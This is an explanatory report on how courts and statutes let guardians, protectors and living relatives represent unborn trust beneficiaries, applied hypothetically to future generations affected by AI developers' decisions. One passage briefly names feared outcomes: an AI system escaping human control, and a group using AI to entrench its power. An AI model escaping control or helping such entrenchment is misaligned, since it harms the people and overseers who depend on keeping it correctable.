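# Legal representation of unborn and unascertained beneficiaries, and its use against stewards of advanced AI

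## Beneficiaries who cannot speak, and what it would mean to represent them against an AI steward

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property or powers for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries, or for a purpose, under duties that a court can enforce. The person who sets up the trust, the settlor, usually writes its terms into a deed or will. Families across the English-speaking world commonly use trusts to pass wealth down the generations. Some beneficiaries of these trusts are not yet born when the trustee makes the decisions that determine what they will get, and courts have long had to decide who may speak for them.

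A similar difficulty arises in artificial intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers of advanced AI systems, have legal documents that name humanity as the party the companies are to serve, and most of humanity, if things go well, has yet to be born. Whether anyone could speak for those people in court, and affect what the companies do, depends partly on how the older legal devices work. These are easiest to see in a small worked example.

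### A fund of £10 million

Suppose a businessman puts £10 million in trust. His daughter Helen receives the income for life, and when she dies the capital goes to Helen's grandchildren. She has a fourteen-year-old son but no grandchildren yet. This example ignores who would take the capital if she never has any. Lawyers call Helen the life tenant and whoever takes the capital after her the remainderman. The explanatory notes to Britain's *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* compare capital to a tree and income to its fruit. If the trust owns an office block, the building is the tree and the rent is the fruit.

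The trustees could buy either of two investments. One is a mixed portfolio that pays out 3% of its value each year and grows by 2%. The other is a wasting asset, meaning one that loses value over time, such as a fixed-term lease. It pays out 8% of its value each year and shrinks by 3%. Both earn 5% a year overall, so neither purchase looks careless. If Helen lives another twenty years, the results are as follows, ignoring tax and inflation.

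| | Mixed portfolio | Wasting asset |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's income in the first year | £300,000 | £800,000 |
| Helen's income over twenty years | £7.29 million | £12.17 million |
| Capital left for the grandchildren | £14.86 million | £5.44 million |

Helen is better off with the wasting asset in each of the twenty years, by £4.88 million in total, but it costs her grandchildren £9.42 million.

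Trustees are not free to do this, because they must keep a fair balance between those entitled to income and those entitled to capital, a duty judges call holding an even hand. In *HM Revenue & Customs v Trustees of the Peter Clay Discretionary Trust*, a tax case, Lindsay (2007) reviewed the older authorities on this conflict, including an 1802 case in which the court dealt with a wasting asset by having it sold, so as "to give everyone an equal chance". The 2013 Act abolished that rule for new trusts, unless the settlor writes it back in, but left the general duty of balance in place. No fixed rule therefore requires the sale in a fund set up today, and somebody has to complain that the balance is unfair.

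Nobody now alive has a reason to complain. Helen is getting more money, her son has no share in the capital and lives in a richer household, and the trustees have a contented beneficiary. If they had instead given Helen too little income for the sake of growth, she would have called her solicitor within the year. *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, describes both complaints (too little income now, or too much lending that erodes the real value of the capital) and treats stating the even-hand duty as easier than giving it "a practical bite". Helen's family has an earlier problem, because only one of the two possible complainants exists. The grandchildren may be able to sue once they are born, but by then Helen will have spent the income and the trustees may have died or run out of money.

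Helen's grandchildren are unborn beneficiaries, who will have a right to the capital if they are born. An unascertained beneficiary may already be alive, but nobody can yet tell who they are, because that depends on a future event. If the deed instead gave the capital to whichever of Helen's five nieces and nephews outlive her, all five might be adults with their own lawyers, but none would know whether they would receive the money. *Unborn Beneficiaries*, a note by the Ontario law firm Hull & Hull, describes how ordinary wills create both kinds of interest through substitute gifts, which take effect if, for example, the first person named dies too soon.

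The distinction matters under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, which lets an English court agree to changes in a trust on behalf of people who cannot agree for themselves. One paragraph covers "any person unborn". Another covers people who may join a class at a future date, except those who would already belong to it if that date had been the day of the application. If Helen had died that day, all five nieces and nephews would have taken a share, so the court cannot consent for them and each must answer in person. Future generations are the harder case because they are unborn in the strict sense and, unlike an unascertained nephew, cannot attend the hearing.

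### Somebody who can sue

Ann Cracherode died in 1802, leaving about £30,000 for the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her cousins sued. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, Sir William Grant held in 1804 that the gift failed, Lord Eldon upheld him in 1805, and the money went to the next of kin. Morris (2020), in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, quotes Grant's best-known sentence: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." The reasoning was that if nobody could hold the bishop to the terms of the gift, he could do as he liked with the money, which would make him its owner. Eldon reasoned that a court must be able to correct a bad trustee, and to carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies, and that it can do neither when the objects are too vague to check anyone's conduct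 against.

Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle. Viscount Simonds gave the reason for it in *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales* (1959): "a purpose or object cannot sue". Charities are the main exception, since the Attorney General, a law officer of the government, can usually enforce a charitable trust for the public. The gift to Helen's grandchildren satisfies the principle because they will be identifiable people with definite claims, but this does not ensure that anyone today has a motive to defend the capital.

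Morris recounts a dispute over whether the person who enforces a trust must be a beneficiary. David Hayton argued that the settlor need only name an enforcer, a person who has the right to make the trustees carry out the purpose but no share in the property. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands have legislated for trusts of that kind. Paul Matthews replied that a trust consists of duties owed to people who hold the matching rights, and that enforcement by someone without an interest turns it into something like a contract. Morris agrees with Matthews and adds the practical objection that an enforcer may do nothing, or may conspire with the trustee to steal the fund, so the settlor needs a second enforcer to watch the first. Kelvin Low has asked why, if the enforcer is more reliable than the trustee, the settlor does not make the enforcer the trustee.

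English judges have departed from the strict view at least once. In *Re Denley* (1969), Mr Justice Goff upheld a trust of land for a sports ground used mainly by a company's employees. The employees owned no share of the land, but they were identifiable individuals, and he gave them standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Morris thinks the decision was wrong but concedes that it is still good law.

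The conceptual side of this dispute matters less than it may seem for new arrangements, because a legislature can override it, as Bermuda's did. The practical side is harder to avoid, because anyone who represents people who do not exist yet has, in that capacity, no share in what they are defending, and the people they represent cannot dismiss them.

### Four devices

"Representative" will serve as the general word for anyone who speaks for absent beneficiaries, whatever the legal title. Four devices recur.

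A guardian ad litem is a person whom a court appoints to represent, in one proceeding, someone who cannot speak for themselves. A California judge may appoint one for an unborn beneficiary whose interest would otherwise be inadequately represented (Public.Law, *Probate Code section 1003*). English judges have a similar power under procedural rule 19.9 (Ministry of Justice, *Part 19*).

Virtual representation is the rule that a living person may represent and bind an absent person whose interest is substantially identical. Helen could not do this for her grandchildren on the choice of investment, because her interest is opposed to theirs.

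Court approval means that a judge agrees on the absent person's behalf, for example to a change in the trust or the settlement of a lawsuit. Under the 1958 Act, a judge may normally approve a change for an unborn person only if it would benefit that person.

A protector is someone other than the trustee to whom a trust deed gives powers over the trust. These powers typically include a veto over the trustees' more important decisions, according to the Privy Council's *Press Summary of A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026). The judgment itself, *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026), notes that "protector" is "not a term of art" and that the deed decides what the holder may do.

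### AI stewards and the people who come later

In this report, an AI steward is a company board, trustee body, foundation or public agency that controls advanced AI and claims or is required to do so for the benefit of others. OpenAI's board and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are possible examples.

The case for giving future people a stake in a steward's decisions resembles the case of the wasting asset. When a company releases a powerful system early, its investors earn income and its customers get the use of the system now, while the people who would bear any long-run harm are, like Helen's grandchildren, not there to object. Some mistaken releases cannot be undone. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. People who press the argument furthest worry about larger losses, such as a system that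 escapes human control or a small group that uses AI to entrench itself in power for generations. The most extreme loss is human extinction, after which the later beneficiaries would never exist.

People still disagree about how likely any of this is. Representing future people is also harder than representing the grandchildren in the family fund, who plainly want more capital and whose loss from the wasting asset can be calculated. Future people might lose badly from reckless AI development, but they might also gain more than anyone else if medicines or scientific knowledge arrive sooner. Their representative would have to decide what they want before arguing for it, without figures to rely on.

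### Five questions

A court can appoint a representative and still leave his duties and powers unclear. In October 2023 an English judge appointed a Mr Jacob, a law-firm partner who specialises in trusts and estates, to represent the estate of the late Mr Bourlakov in litigation. The court also ordered that Jacob be given copies of any material to which Bourlakov would have been entitled. Wilberforce Chambers, a set of barristers, reports that by February 2024 Jacob had returned to court for guidance on his duties, including whether he had to consult people with a possible interest in the estate. He also asked what rights he had to information and whether he could bring counterclaims or settle.

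His difficulties come close to a checklist, and five questions will do for any representative:

1. Who appoints the representative?
2. To whom does the representative owe duties?
3. What can the representative find out?
4. What can the representative make a court do?
5. Whom does the result bind?

Appointment matters because the party under scrutiny often has a role in choosing the representative. Under rule 19.9, any party to the claim, including the trustee, may apply for the order, though the judge makes it. Sometimes there is nobody suitable to appoint. Holmes (2025), in *Rep Sol instead of Rep Ben*, notes that a class of unborn people has no member who could act, so the trustee may present one or more sides of the argument, or the trustee's barrister may present all of them. That may be tolerable when a neutral trustee wants to know what a will means, but an AI company in the same position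 would be presenting the case against its own conduct.

A representative's duties determine whose losses count. The official comment to the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, allows one kind of representative to consider the general benefit to living members of the family, according to a note on the legal publishing site JD Supra that quotes the passage. Under that rule, a representative of Helen's grandchildren could take her extra £4.88 million into account. A representative who could likewise consider the benefit to living users of an AI system might oppose very few releases.

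A representative would need the valuations of Helen's fund to see the damage, because the annual income alone would suggest that the trustees had done well. Jacob could ask for whatever the dead man would have been entitled to see. A representative of future generations could not ask for a company's safety tests on the same basis, because future generations have no right to see them unless a statute or the company's charter creates one.

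A representative may be able to make a court hear an argument, order the trustees to hand over documents or halt a purchase, or even remove them. But a person without standing may have an excellent complaint that no judge will decide.

A court's decision can bind people who are absent from the case, and this can hurt them. In a 2019 Supreme Court judgment that Radcliffe Chambers (2021) quote, Lord Sumption called it a fundamental principle of justice that nobody comes under a court's jurisdiction without notice that lets them be heard. The unborn cannot be given notice, so they have a representative instead, and under rule 19.9 the judgment then normally binds them. The same rule requires a judge to approve any settlement, and the judge may approve it on finding that it benefits everyone represented.

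Being heard, being able to block a decision and being bound by the outcome are therefore separate, and a legal device can provide one without the others. A guardian can tell the judge that the wasting asset will cost the grandchildren £9.42 million, and the judge may still approve the purchase. If the deed requires a protector's consent, the protector can block the purchase without a hearing by declining to sign. If the judge approves the purchase after hearing the guardian, the grandchildren ordinarily cannot reopen it at twenty-five.

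Trustees benefit from that last result. The National Archives' *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn*, a judgment about trustees seeking guidance, quotes an old textbook's rule that a trustee is not liable for what he does under the court's direction. An AI steward might likewise come to welcome a guardian for future generations if the guardian had no power beyond speaking and the resulting ruling barred later claims.

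## Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank: court-appointed guardians for absent beneficiaries

A 1937 New York statute gave banks a routine way of getting such rulings. It let a trust company pool many small trusts, which rising overheads had made unattractive to banks, into one common fund. Beneficiaries had sued the banks after the crash of 1929, so the banks also lobbied for a procedure in which they would periodically submit the fund's accounts to a court (Villano, *Mullane, Financialization, and Procedural Pliability*). Once the judge approved the accounts, no beneficiary could challenge how the bank had managed the money in that period. Governor Herbert Lehman's papers show that he had misgivings about the bill but signed it (Leubsdorf 2015, *Unmasking Mullane*).

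Central Hanover Bank and Trust Company set up its common fund in January 1946 and brought its first accounts to court in March 1947. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the fund held nearly $3 million from 113 trusts. The trusts had many beneficiaries, some of whom lived outside New York. The bank notified them of the case as the statute prescribed, by publishing a notice in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks. The notice listed the trusts but did not name any beneficiaries.

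The judge appointed two lawyers as guardians, and nobody else appeared. Kenneth Mullane represented everyone with a present or future interest in the fund's income who did not appear for themselves, and James Vaughan did the same for the principal (capital).

Mullane objected that newspaper notice was inadequate, so the court had no power to bind the people he represented. His brief, quoted in *Reorienting the Process Due* (Resnik, 2017), warned that a bank could use a common fund as "a dumping ground for its own shaky and depreciated securities". He lost in three New York courts before he won in the U.S. Supreme Court. Vaughan did not object, and in the Supreme Court he appeared on the same side as the bank. He may have had a good reason, since a guardian's fees can come out of the fund and a hopeless challenge would have cost his own clients money, but those clients could not ask him about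 it.

### What the Court required

Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the majority, began with what the beneficiaries could lose. The ruling would end every claim they had against the bank for mismanaging the fund during the period of the accounts. They might also have to pay for a contest that a stranger conducted in their names without their knowledge. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take property without due process of law, so New York owed these people a fair chance to object. Ordinarily a beneficiary can rely on the trustee to warn of threats to their interests, but here the trustee was the opponent. Jackson also noted that no one expected the guardian to contact the people he represented.

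His test was whether the notice was reasonably calculated, in the circumstances, to reach the people affected. Newspaper notice failed that test for beneficiaries whose names and addresses were on the bank's books. The bank already mailed them their income and could mail them a letter about the case. Newspaper notice was enough for people whom nobody could identify or trace. It would probably never reach them, but no other method was much more likely to. The Court also excused the bank from searching for people with future or conjectural interests, even if an investigation could have found them. The cost of keeping track of so many remote beneficiaries would have wiped out the savings from pooling. Justice Burton dissented and would have left the question of notice to the state.

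Helen's grandchildren, in the £10 million example, belong with the future interests. No letter could reach them, so they depend on their guardian and on whether the living beneficiaries object when they get their own letters. Jackson thought those letters gave some protection to everyone, because all beneficiaries share an interest in an honest trustee and an intact fund, and an objection that succeeds for one helps them all. That is right if the bank is dumping bad securities into the fund, but not if the trustees are buying a wasting asset, since Helen would learn from her letter that her income had gone up and would have little reason to object. Leubsdorf concludes that the ruling "glossed over" conflicts of this kind among the beneficiaries.

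The later record is not encouraging, though it is hard to interpret. Resnik, relying on Leubsdorf's research, reports that nobody has found a challenge by a beneficiary to one of these accountings in the following decades, or a successful challenge by a guardian. According to Villano, the money in American common trust funds grew from $425 million to $3.5 billion over the first decade or so. The banks may have managed it well because they knew a court would review the accounts, or the guardians may not have looked very hard. Resnik thinks the number of objections is the wrong measure and that the real gain was publicity, since the letters forced banks and courts to do this work in the open. The unborn benefit from that publicity only if a living reader takes up their side.

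### How a guardian gets the job and who pays

A judge appoints a guardian ad litem, usually at someone's request. In California, the trustee or any other interested person may make the request, or the court may act on its own. The candidate must first disclose any conflict of interest and any family or business tie to the parties, and must report new conflicts as they arise (Public.Law reproduces the rule). In Virginia, the Code's *Pleadings; parties; orders; notice* requires the judge to put the reasons for the appointment on the record.

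The court fixes the guardian's fee and decides who pays it. The money often comes out of the property in dispute, so the absent beneficiaries pay for a lawyer they did not choose. They cannot tell the guardian whether to fight or settle, as an ordinary client could, so the guardian has to work out from the trust deed and the accounts what their interests require. The appointment lasts for one proceeding. During it, only the court can dismiss the guardian, and afterwards nobody has the job of checking whether the trustees kept to what they agreed.

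California, Illinois and Virginia let one guardian act for several people only if their interests do not conflict. If New York's court had appointed a single guardian for both income and principal, one lawyer would have decided privately how to trade income against capital, before the judge had heard an argument for either. With two guardians, the judge hears both sides. It is less clear how finely the beneficiaries should be divided. The people Vaughan represented must have included some who expected their capital soon and others who might wait forty years, and the same investment might not have suited both.

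More guardians also mean more fees. The *AB 565 Fact Sheet* (2025), which supported a California bill on the subject, says that going to court for approval or for a guardian is costly and time-consuming. The bill avoids this expense by letting living people with the same interest, rather than an outsider, represent the unborn.

### Hatch v. Riggs: a guardian who can consent

Mullane's task was to object, whereas Anna Hatch needed a guardian who could agree to a change to her trust. In 1923 she had put her property into an irrevocable trust that paid her the income for life. The capital would go to whomever she named in her will or, if she named nobody, to her next of kin. By the 1960s she was living in a one-bedroom apartment in Long Beach, California, and wanted an extra $5,000 a year from the capital.

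Hatch's lawyers relied on a medieval doctrine called worthier title, under which a gift to one's own heirs counts as a gift to oneself. That would have made her the only beneficiary and free to change the trust. The D.C. Circuit rejected the doctrine in *Anna P. Hatch, Appellant, v. the Riggs National Bank et al., Appellees* (1966), so Hatch lost, but the judges suggested how she might win. Any trust can be changed if the settlor and all the beneficiaries consent. Her two sisters, who would have been her heirs had she died that day, could consent, one of them through a guardian. The trial court could appoint another guardian for the unborn and anyone else who might turn out to be an heir. It should do so only if the present heirs agreed and there was a reasonable possibility that the change adequately protected the other potential heirs.

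The judges also explained why such a guardian might consent in good faith. Hatch could will the capital to a stranger, so her heirs might get nothing. If she took more money now and in return put some assets into a trust for the heirs that she could not alter, they would exchange an uncertain share for a secure one. For example, a guaranteed $120,000 would be worth more to them than an even chance of receiving $200,000.

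Hatch went back to the trial court, which appointed Robert Scott as guardian for the unborn heirs. By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Hatch v. Riggs National Bank* (1968), Hatch, Scott and the existing heirs had reached an agreement. Only the trustee, Riggs National Bank, refused to agree, arguing that no District of Columbia statute authorised a guardian for the unborn. Judge Sirica reviewed cases from other states and nine law review comments on the appeal, and found that most courts facing the question had recognised a power to appoint such guardians without a statute. He compared the unborn to infants, for whom federal courts already appointed guardians. He added that a court must also consider the unfairness to living people if it does nothing.

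He approved the change, finding that it fully protected any unborn heirs. His opinion does not set out the terms, so a reader cannot tell whether the heirs received anything like the exchange the appeal court had described. Because the bank contested only the court's authority, nobody in the case argued that the unborn were getting a bad bargain.

Before 1966, the unborn heirs had a nearly perfect veto, because the trust could not change without their consent and they could not give it. The appointment of a guardian gave Hatch somebody to negotiate with. This may have been better for everyone, since a veto that nobody can lift also blocks good bargains. But a representative with the power to consent can leave absent people less protected than they were when nobody could speak for them.

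### Counting the benefit to living relatives

The Montana Code Annotated's *Guardian ad litem* (2011) lets a guardian agree to change or end a trust on an unborn beneficiary's behalf because of the "general family benefit" to living relatives. California has a rule in almost the same words, which Counsel Stack's *California § 15405* reproduces.

Section 305 of the Uniform Trust Code, the model statute, has a milder version. Under Maine's enactment of it, in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, a representative "may consider" the general benefit to living members of the family. The North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 36C-3-305* goes further by allowing a representative to base a decision to consent on a finding that living family members would generally benefit, so that benefit can be the whole reason for consenting.

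According to Section 305's official comment, quoted by JD Supra, a representative can also act in a settlement that the family makes out of court, unlike a guardian ad litem. The judge who appoints the representative may therefore never see the settlement.

There is a good case for the rule. The Colorado Bar Association's *Part 3 Representation* treats it as substituted judgment, which means deciding as the represented person would have decided. Most people would give up part of an inheritance to pay for a grandmother's nursing care, but a guardian who may consider only financial benefit has to refuse on behalf of grandchildren who would probably have agreed. Money spent on the living can also benefit the unborn indirectly, through their parents' education or the home they grow up in.

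Problems arise when the sums are larger. Suppose Helen's trustees ask a guardian to approve a change that lets them buy the wasting asset, which would cost her grandchildren £9.42 million. Under the Maine wording, a sensible guardian would probably still refuse. Under North Carolina's, the guardian could find that Helen and her son would be better off and consent on that ground. The Montana section requires a court proceeding and "appropriate" consent, but it does not limit the loss.

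More than one person also looks out for the living beneficiary. Helen has her own lawyer, and a judge who follows *Hatch* will consider whether refusing would be unfair to her. The grandchildren have only one representative, and the rule allows that person to decide for Helen's benefit too. Colorado added a duty of good faith for court-appointed representatives, which addresses corruption, but a guardian acting in good faith can still be generous to Helen with the grandchildren's money.

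The argument from substituted judgment is weaker outside a family. People make sacrifices for their grandmother because she is family, and someone born in 2150 will have no such tie to the customers of a company in 2026. A legislature that wants a guardian for future generations to oppose the interests of the living should expressly exclude this rule.

### A California statute and the climate

In its 1966 opinion, the D.C. Circuit cited section 373.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure as an example of a statute authorising guardians for the unborn. A California appeal court had refused such a guardian in a 1945 trust case because no statute authorised it, and the legislature then enacted one. The legislature last amended the section in 1961, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 373.5*.

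In 2016 *Appointing Guardians to Represent Future Generations*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, suggested using the section to represent future generations affected by climate change. The section covers people "not in being" who may become "legally or equitably interested in any property", and it applies in any action affecting that property. Rising seas may destroy coastal land that future people would have owned, and a changing climate may make their water rights worthless. Present and future generations also have conflicting interests in climate policy, much as a life tenant and a remainderman do. The post concedes that this use may be "a bit too much of a stretch", and concludes more modestly that legal representation for future people has a respectable history.

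The doubt seems justified for privately owned land. Someone who buys a beach house in 2090 will get their legal interest in it from the present owner, who owes them nothing today and may let the house fall into the sea. Helen's case differs because her grandchildren's right to the capital limits what the trustees can do for her now. The post's other suggestion is stronger. Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds certain natural resources, such as tidal waters, for the benefit of the public, so future members of the public look more like beneficiaries. A judge hearing a dispute over those resources might well find it useful to hear a lawyer argue for the people of 2090. Whether future generations can bring a climate case themselves is a separate problem, which arose in the *Juliana* suit against the federal government.

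The post does not discuss the drawback of appointing a guardian, which is that the people represented can lose their claims. Its quotation from section 373.5 stops just before the clause that makes the judgment conclusive on everyone for whom the court appointed the guardian. The full text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, also lets the guardian settle the case or release those people's claims, if the court approves. A guardian who used today's forecasts to settle a dispute over a stretch of coast could therefore leave people in 2090 with no claim, even if the sea had risen twice as far as expected.

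### The same statute against an AI company

Suppose a California company plans to publish the weights of a model that outside researchers think is dangerous, and a campaigner wants a guardian for everyone born after 2050. Section 373.5 lets the court in which an action "is pending" appoint one, so the campaigner cannot ask for a guardian until somebody has brought a case, and the case must concern or affect property.

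A shareholder's suit against the directors over the release might qualify, since it could affect the value of the company. The guardian's clients would then have to be people who may become legally or equitably interested in that property. People born after 2050 may have a great deal at stake in what the company does, but that doesn't give them an interest in its property, just as living below a dam doesn't make someone a part owner of it. A generous judge might reply that any of them could one day buy a share. On that reading, the section would cover everybody in every case about property, which a legislature writing for trusts and estates probably didn't intend.

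Even a guardian who got past this point could not challenge a company's release decisions unless a statute, a charter or a trust gave the people of 2050 a right to control those decisions. A guardian can assert only the rights that the absent people already have. The beneficiaries of the common fund had a right to hold the bank liable for negligence before the court appointed Mullane, and the trust deed in *Hatch* had already given the heirs an interest in the capital.

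The guardian's expenses are a further obstacle, because the section charges them to the property or to whoever brought the case. Without a trust fund, the shareholder who sued could end up paying for the guardian's lawyers and technical experts. A company that brought its own case, for example to have a court approve a transfer of assets, could easily afford those expenses. The company could also ask for the guardian, because the section allows any party to do so. If the appointment stood, the judgment would bind the people of 2050, just as the accounting in New York was meant to bind the bank's beneficiaries.

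Some unborn people would satisfy section 373.5 as written. If a founder of the company puts shares in trust for her children and then for her grandchildren, and a lawsuit threatens the value of those shares, a California court could appoint a guardian for the unborn grandchildren. The guardian would have to protect the value of the shares, and might have to argue for releasing the model if a delay would lower that value.

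## The Uniform Trust Code and California's 2026 rules: living people as stand-ins for the unborn

Somebody has to find a guardian ad litem and a judge has to appoint one, often at the trust's expense. Virtual representation avoids most of this by letting a decision that a living person makes for herself also bind an unborn beneficiary who stands to gain or lose in the same way.

The Uniform Trust Code of 2000 put this into written rules, and by 2022, 36 American jurisdictions had adopted some version of the code. In the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*, David English, the law professor who led the drafting, ranks representation first among the code's successes. He also observes that trusts now last longer and that families are more eager to keep disputes out of court. Longer trusts have more unborn beneficiaries, and judges see less of what happens to those beneficiaries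 when families avoid court.

Section 303 of the code allows representation by people who already have some responsibility for the absent person, such as guardians, agents under a power of attorney and parents. A parent may represent and bind an unborn child if no court has appointed a guardian and the parent and child have no conflict of interest. Section 304 extends the power, again only where there is no conflict, to anyone with a "substantially identical interest" in "the particular question or dispute", in the wording of the Maine Legislature's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest*.

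Another section of the code lets the people with an interest in a trust settle most matters by private agreement, including whether the trustee is liable for a past mistake. The agreement must respect the trust's main purposes and be one that a court could have approved, but no court has to review it. An aunt who signs on behalf of an unborn niece can therefore give up the niece's claim against a bank that serves as trustee.

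*Brown v. Bibb*, an American judgment on the older case law, justifies trusting the aunt on the ground that "self-interest will prompt" her to protect the unborn while she protects herself. It also attributes the rule to "convenience or necessity". Unlike a guardian ad litem, who has duties to the unborn and usually no stake in the result, a stand-in has a stake and may have no duties to them.

### Who qualifies

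In one example from the code's official comment, a trust benefits the settlor's children as a class, and an adult child can represent siblings who are minors or not yet born. In the comment's other example, whether someone can represent others depends on what is being decided. The person first in line for the capital may represent those who would take it if she died too soon when the question is whether to approve the trustee's accounts, because they all want any missing money back. She may not represent them on whether to end the trust early, because that would give her the capital and leave them with nothing. Nor may she represent them on how to interpret the gift of capital.

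In vertical representation, a person earlier in line to benefit from a trust represents people later in line. Alabama's statute expressly includes it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Virtual Representation Statutes Chart* (2021), while most states that adopted the code rely on the code's comment.

Once Helen's son is an adult, he could probably represent his unborn children on whether the trustees overpaid their stockbroker. But he has a conflict of interest over the purchase of the wasting asset. He has no share in the capital and may inherit whatever Helen saves from her income, and the purchase would give her another £4.88 million. Alabama lets a grandparent step in when a parent has a conflict. Here the grandparent would be Helen, whose conflict is worse, so the general rule against conflicts should exclude her too.

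If Helen already had a six-year-old granddaughter, the girl would have the same interest in the investment as any siblings born later. Her father could represent her. In Delaware, under a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces, he could also represent the unborn siblings because they share her interest. He would still have to be free of any "material conflict", and his hopes of inheriting from Helen might count as one.

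States differ on how closely a representative's interest must match that of the person represented. New York's 1981 statute requires "the same" interest. Despite its heading, the Illinois General Assembly's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest* accepts a "substantially similar" one, and it disqualifies only people with a material conflict. A beneficiary with a slightly different share might therefore qualify as a representative in Illinois but not in New York.

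### How badly a stand-in may do the job

A stand-in who shares an absent person's interest may still defend it badly, but section 304 does not expressly require adequate representation. The drafters left that question to the courts, and their comment refers to section 185 of the Restatement of Property, a 1936 summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under section 185, representation is adequate unless the stand-in was hostile to the absent person's interest, and lack of skill matters only as evidence of hostility.

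That is a very low standard. An aunt who gives up a claim without reading the accounts has been careless, but she has lost her own money too, which suggests she wasn't hostile. Her niece may later be unable to sue the bank, because of the settlement, or the aunt, because the aunt owed her no duty.

There are two arguments for this rule. People who hire bad lawyers ordinarily have to live with the result, and the niece might have hired a bad one herself. Trustees also need to know whether a settlement is final. When they sign, they can ask whether the aunt has a conflict, but they can't easily tell whether a court will think, twenty years later, that she tried hard enough.

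ArentFox Schiff lists eleven states that had added a test of adequacy by 2021, including Iowa, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Texas. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Representation by holders of similar interests* (2012), a stand-in binds an unborn person "only to the extent that the person's interest is adequately represented". In eight of the eleven states, the test replaces an express rule about conflicts of interest. Only Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina have both. An Iowa judge would presumably treat a serious conflict as a sign of inadequacy, and could also ask whether a stand-in with no conflict did any work.

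The Constitution also sets a minimum, at least for court judgments. *Hansberry v. Lee*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1940, concerned an alleged agreement among about five hundred Chicago landowners not to sell or rent their land to Black people. The agreement would take effect only if the owners of 95% of the street frontage signed it. In an earlier case, one landowner had sued to enforce it on behalf of herself and others in her position. She won after both sides accepted that the owners of 95% had signed, though the true figure was about 54%.

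The Hansberrys, a Black family, later acquired land in the area from someone who had bought it from a signer. Neighbours sued, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Hansberrys could not dispute the 95% figure because the earlier judgment bound them as members of the same class. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Some owners wanted to enforce the agreement and others wanted to escape it, so an owner who chose to enforce it could not represent those trying to escape. Justice Stone added that a looser rule would create opportunities for the "fraudulent and collusive sacrifice of the rights of absent parties".

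The landowner in the earlier case represented her own interest well enough to win, but this did not help the Hansberrys because her interest conflicted with theirs. *Hansberry* therefore supports the code's rule against conflicts more directly than it supports a test of competence.

In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected "virtual representation" as a general reason for binding absent people to federal judgments on questions of federal law, SCOTUSblog reports. The opinion drew on an earlier tax case in which a judgment did not bind other taxpayers because the first court had not taken care to protect them and the people suing had not understood themselves to be acting for anyone else. *Taylor* leaves state trust statutes in place. But when relatives settle a trust dispute privately, no judge checks that absent beneficiaries are protected.

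### What California changed

Before 2026, section 15804 of California's Probate Code dealt only with notice. A trustee who had to notify a class of future beneficiaries could in some cases notify the people who would make up the class if it closed that day. Unborn beneficiaries could not consent, so a family that wanted to change an irrevocable trust had to petition a judge or ask for a guardian. According to the *AB 565 Fact Sheet*, a trustee with no clear way to notify an unborn person might also need a court order declaring that the notice had been received.

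The new section lets a representative both receive notice and give consent. The California Bankers Association and the California Lawyers Association sponsored the bill, and the Assembly passed it 74 to 0. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Representation of trust beneficiaries* (2025) records no opposition, but the people with the most to lose from a bad representative could not have submitted objections. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Beverly Hills Bar Association's *September 2026 Legal Updates* (2026).

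Lawyers had wanted this for some time. Rahn, Muntz and Wrenshall (2026), in *A New Kind of Representation*, expect some cases to move faster. Mondaq's *How California Is Fine-Tuning Trust and Estate Administration* predicts a cautious start.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 565* (2025) requires that the representative have no conflict on the matter in question and give any consent in writing. It also lets the represented person object before the consent takes effect, a safeguard that may help a missing relative who is found in time but not someone unborn. A court can still appoint a guardian ad litem, and a parent then loses the power to represent the child.

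A settlor may not consent on a beneficiary's behalf to changing or ending an irrevocable trust. That rule would have mattered to Anna Hatch, who wanted more money from the trust she had created in 1923. The California section generally lets a person who can choose who gets trust property represent those who will get it if no choice is made. Hatch had that kind of power, and her heirs would have received the property if she hadn't used it. Without the rule about settlors, she might have tried to consent for them, and only the rule about conflicts of interest could have stopped her.

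California protected trustees who rely on a representative's consent, but it did not add a test of adequacy. These trustees are not liable for the resulting loss unless they committed a breach of trust intentionally, in bad faith, with gross negligence or with reckless indifference to a beneficiary's interests. Few trustees would risk relying on a stand-in without some protection, but this means the unborn beneficiary may bear the loss when a trustee carelessly overlooks a conflict.

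### Release an AI system now, or wait ten years?

Suppose a legislature made everyone, living and unborn, a beneficiary of an AI developer's duties, and applied section 304 to disputes about those duties. The developer has a system that could produce a treatment adding five years to anyone's life. Releasing it now carries a 2% risk of killing everyone at once. Waiting ten years would bring the same treatment with no risk. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores all other sources of uncertainty.

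| | Expected years of life if released now | Expected years of life after a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old with 8 years left | 12.74 | 8 |
| 20-year-old with 65 years left | 68.6 | 70 |
| Person born in 2060 with an 85-year life | 83.3 | 85 |

The 80-year-old will die before the safe version arrives. Release gives her a 98% chance of thirteen more years, an average of 12.74, while waiting gives her a certain eight. Release would still be better for her if the risk were 38%. The 20-year-old gets the treatment either way, so release only adds risk for her. The same is true of the person born in 2060, whose 85 years already include the treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything, but if this person is born, they will have the same interest as the 20-year-old.

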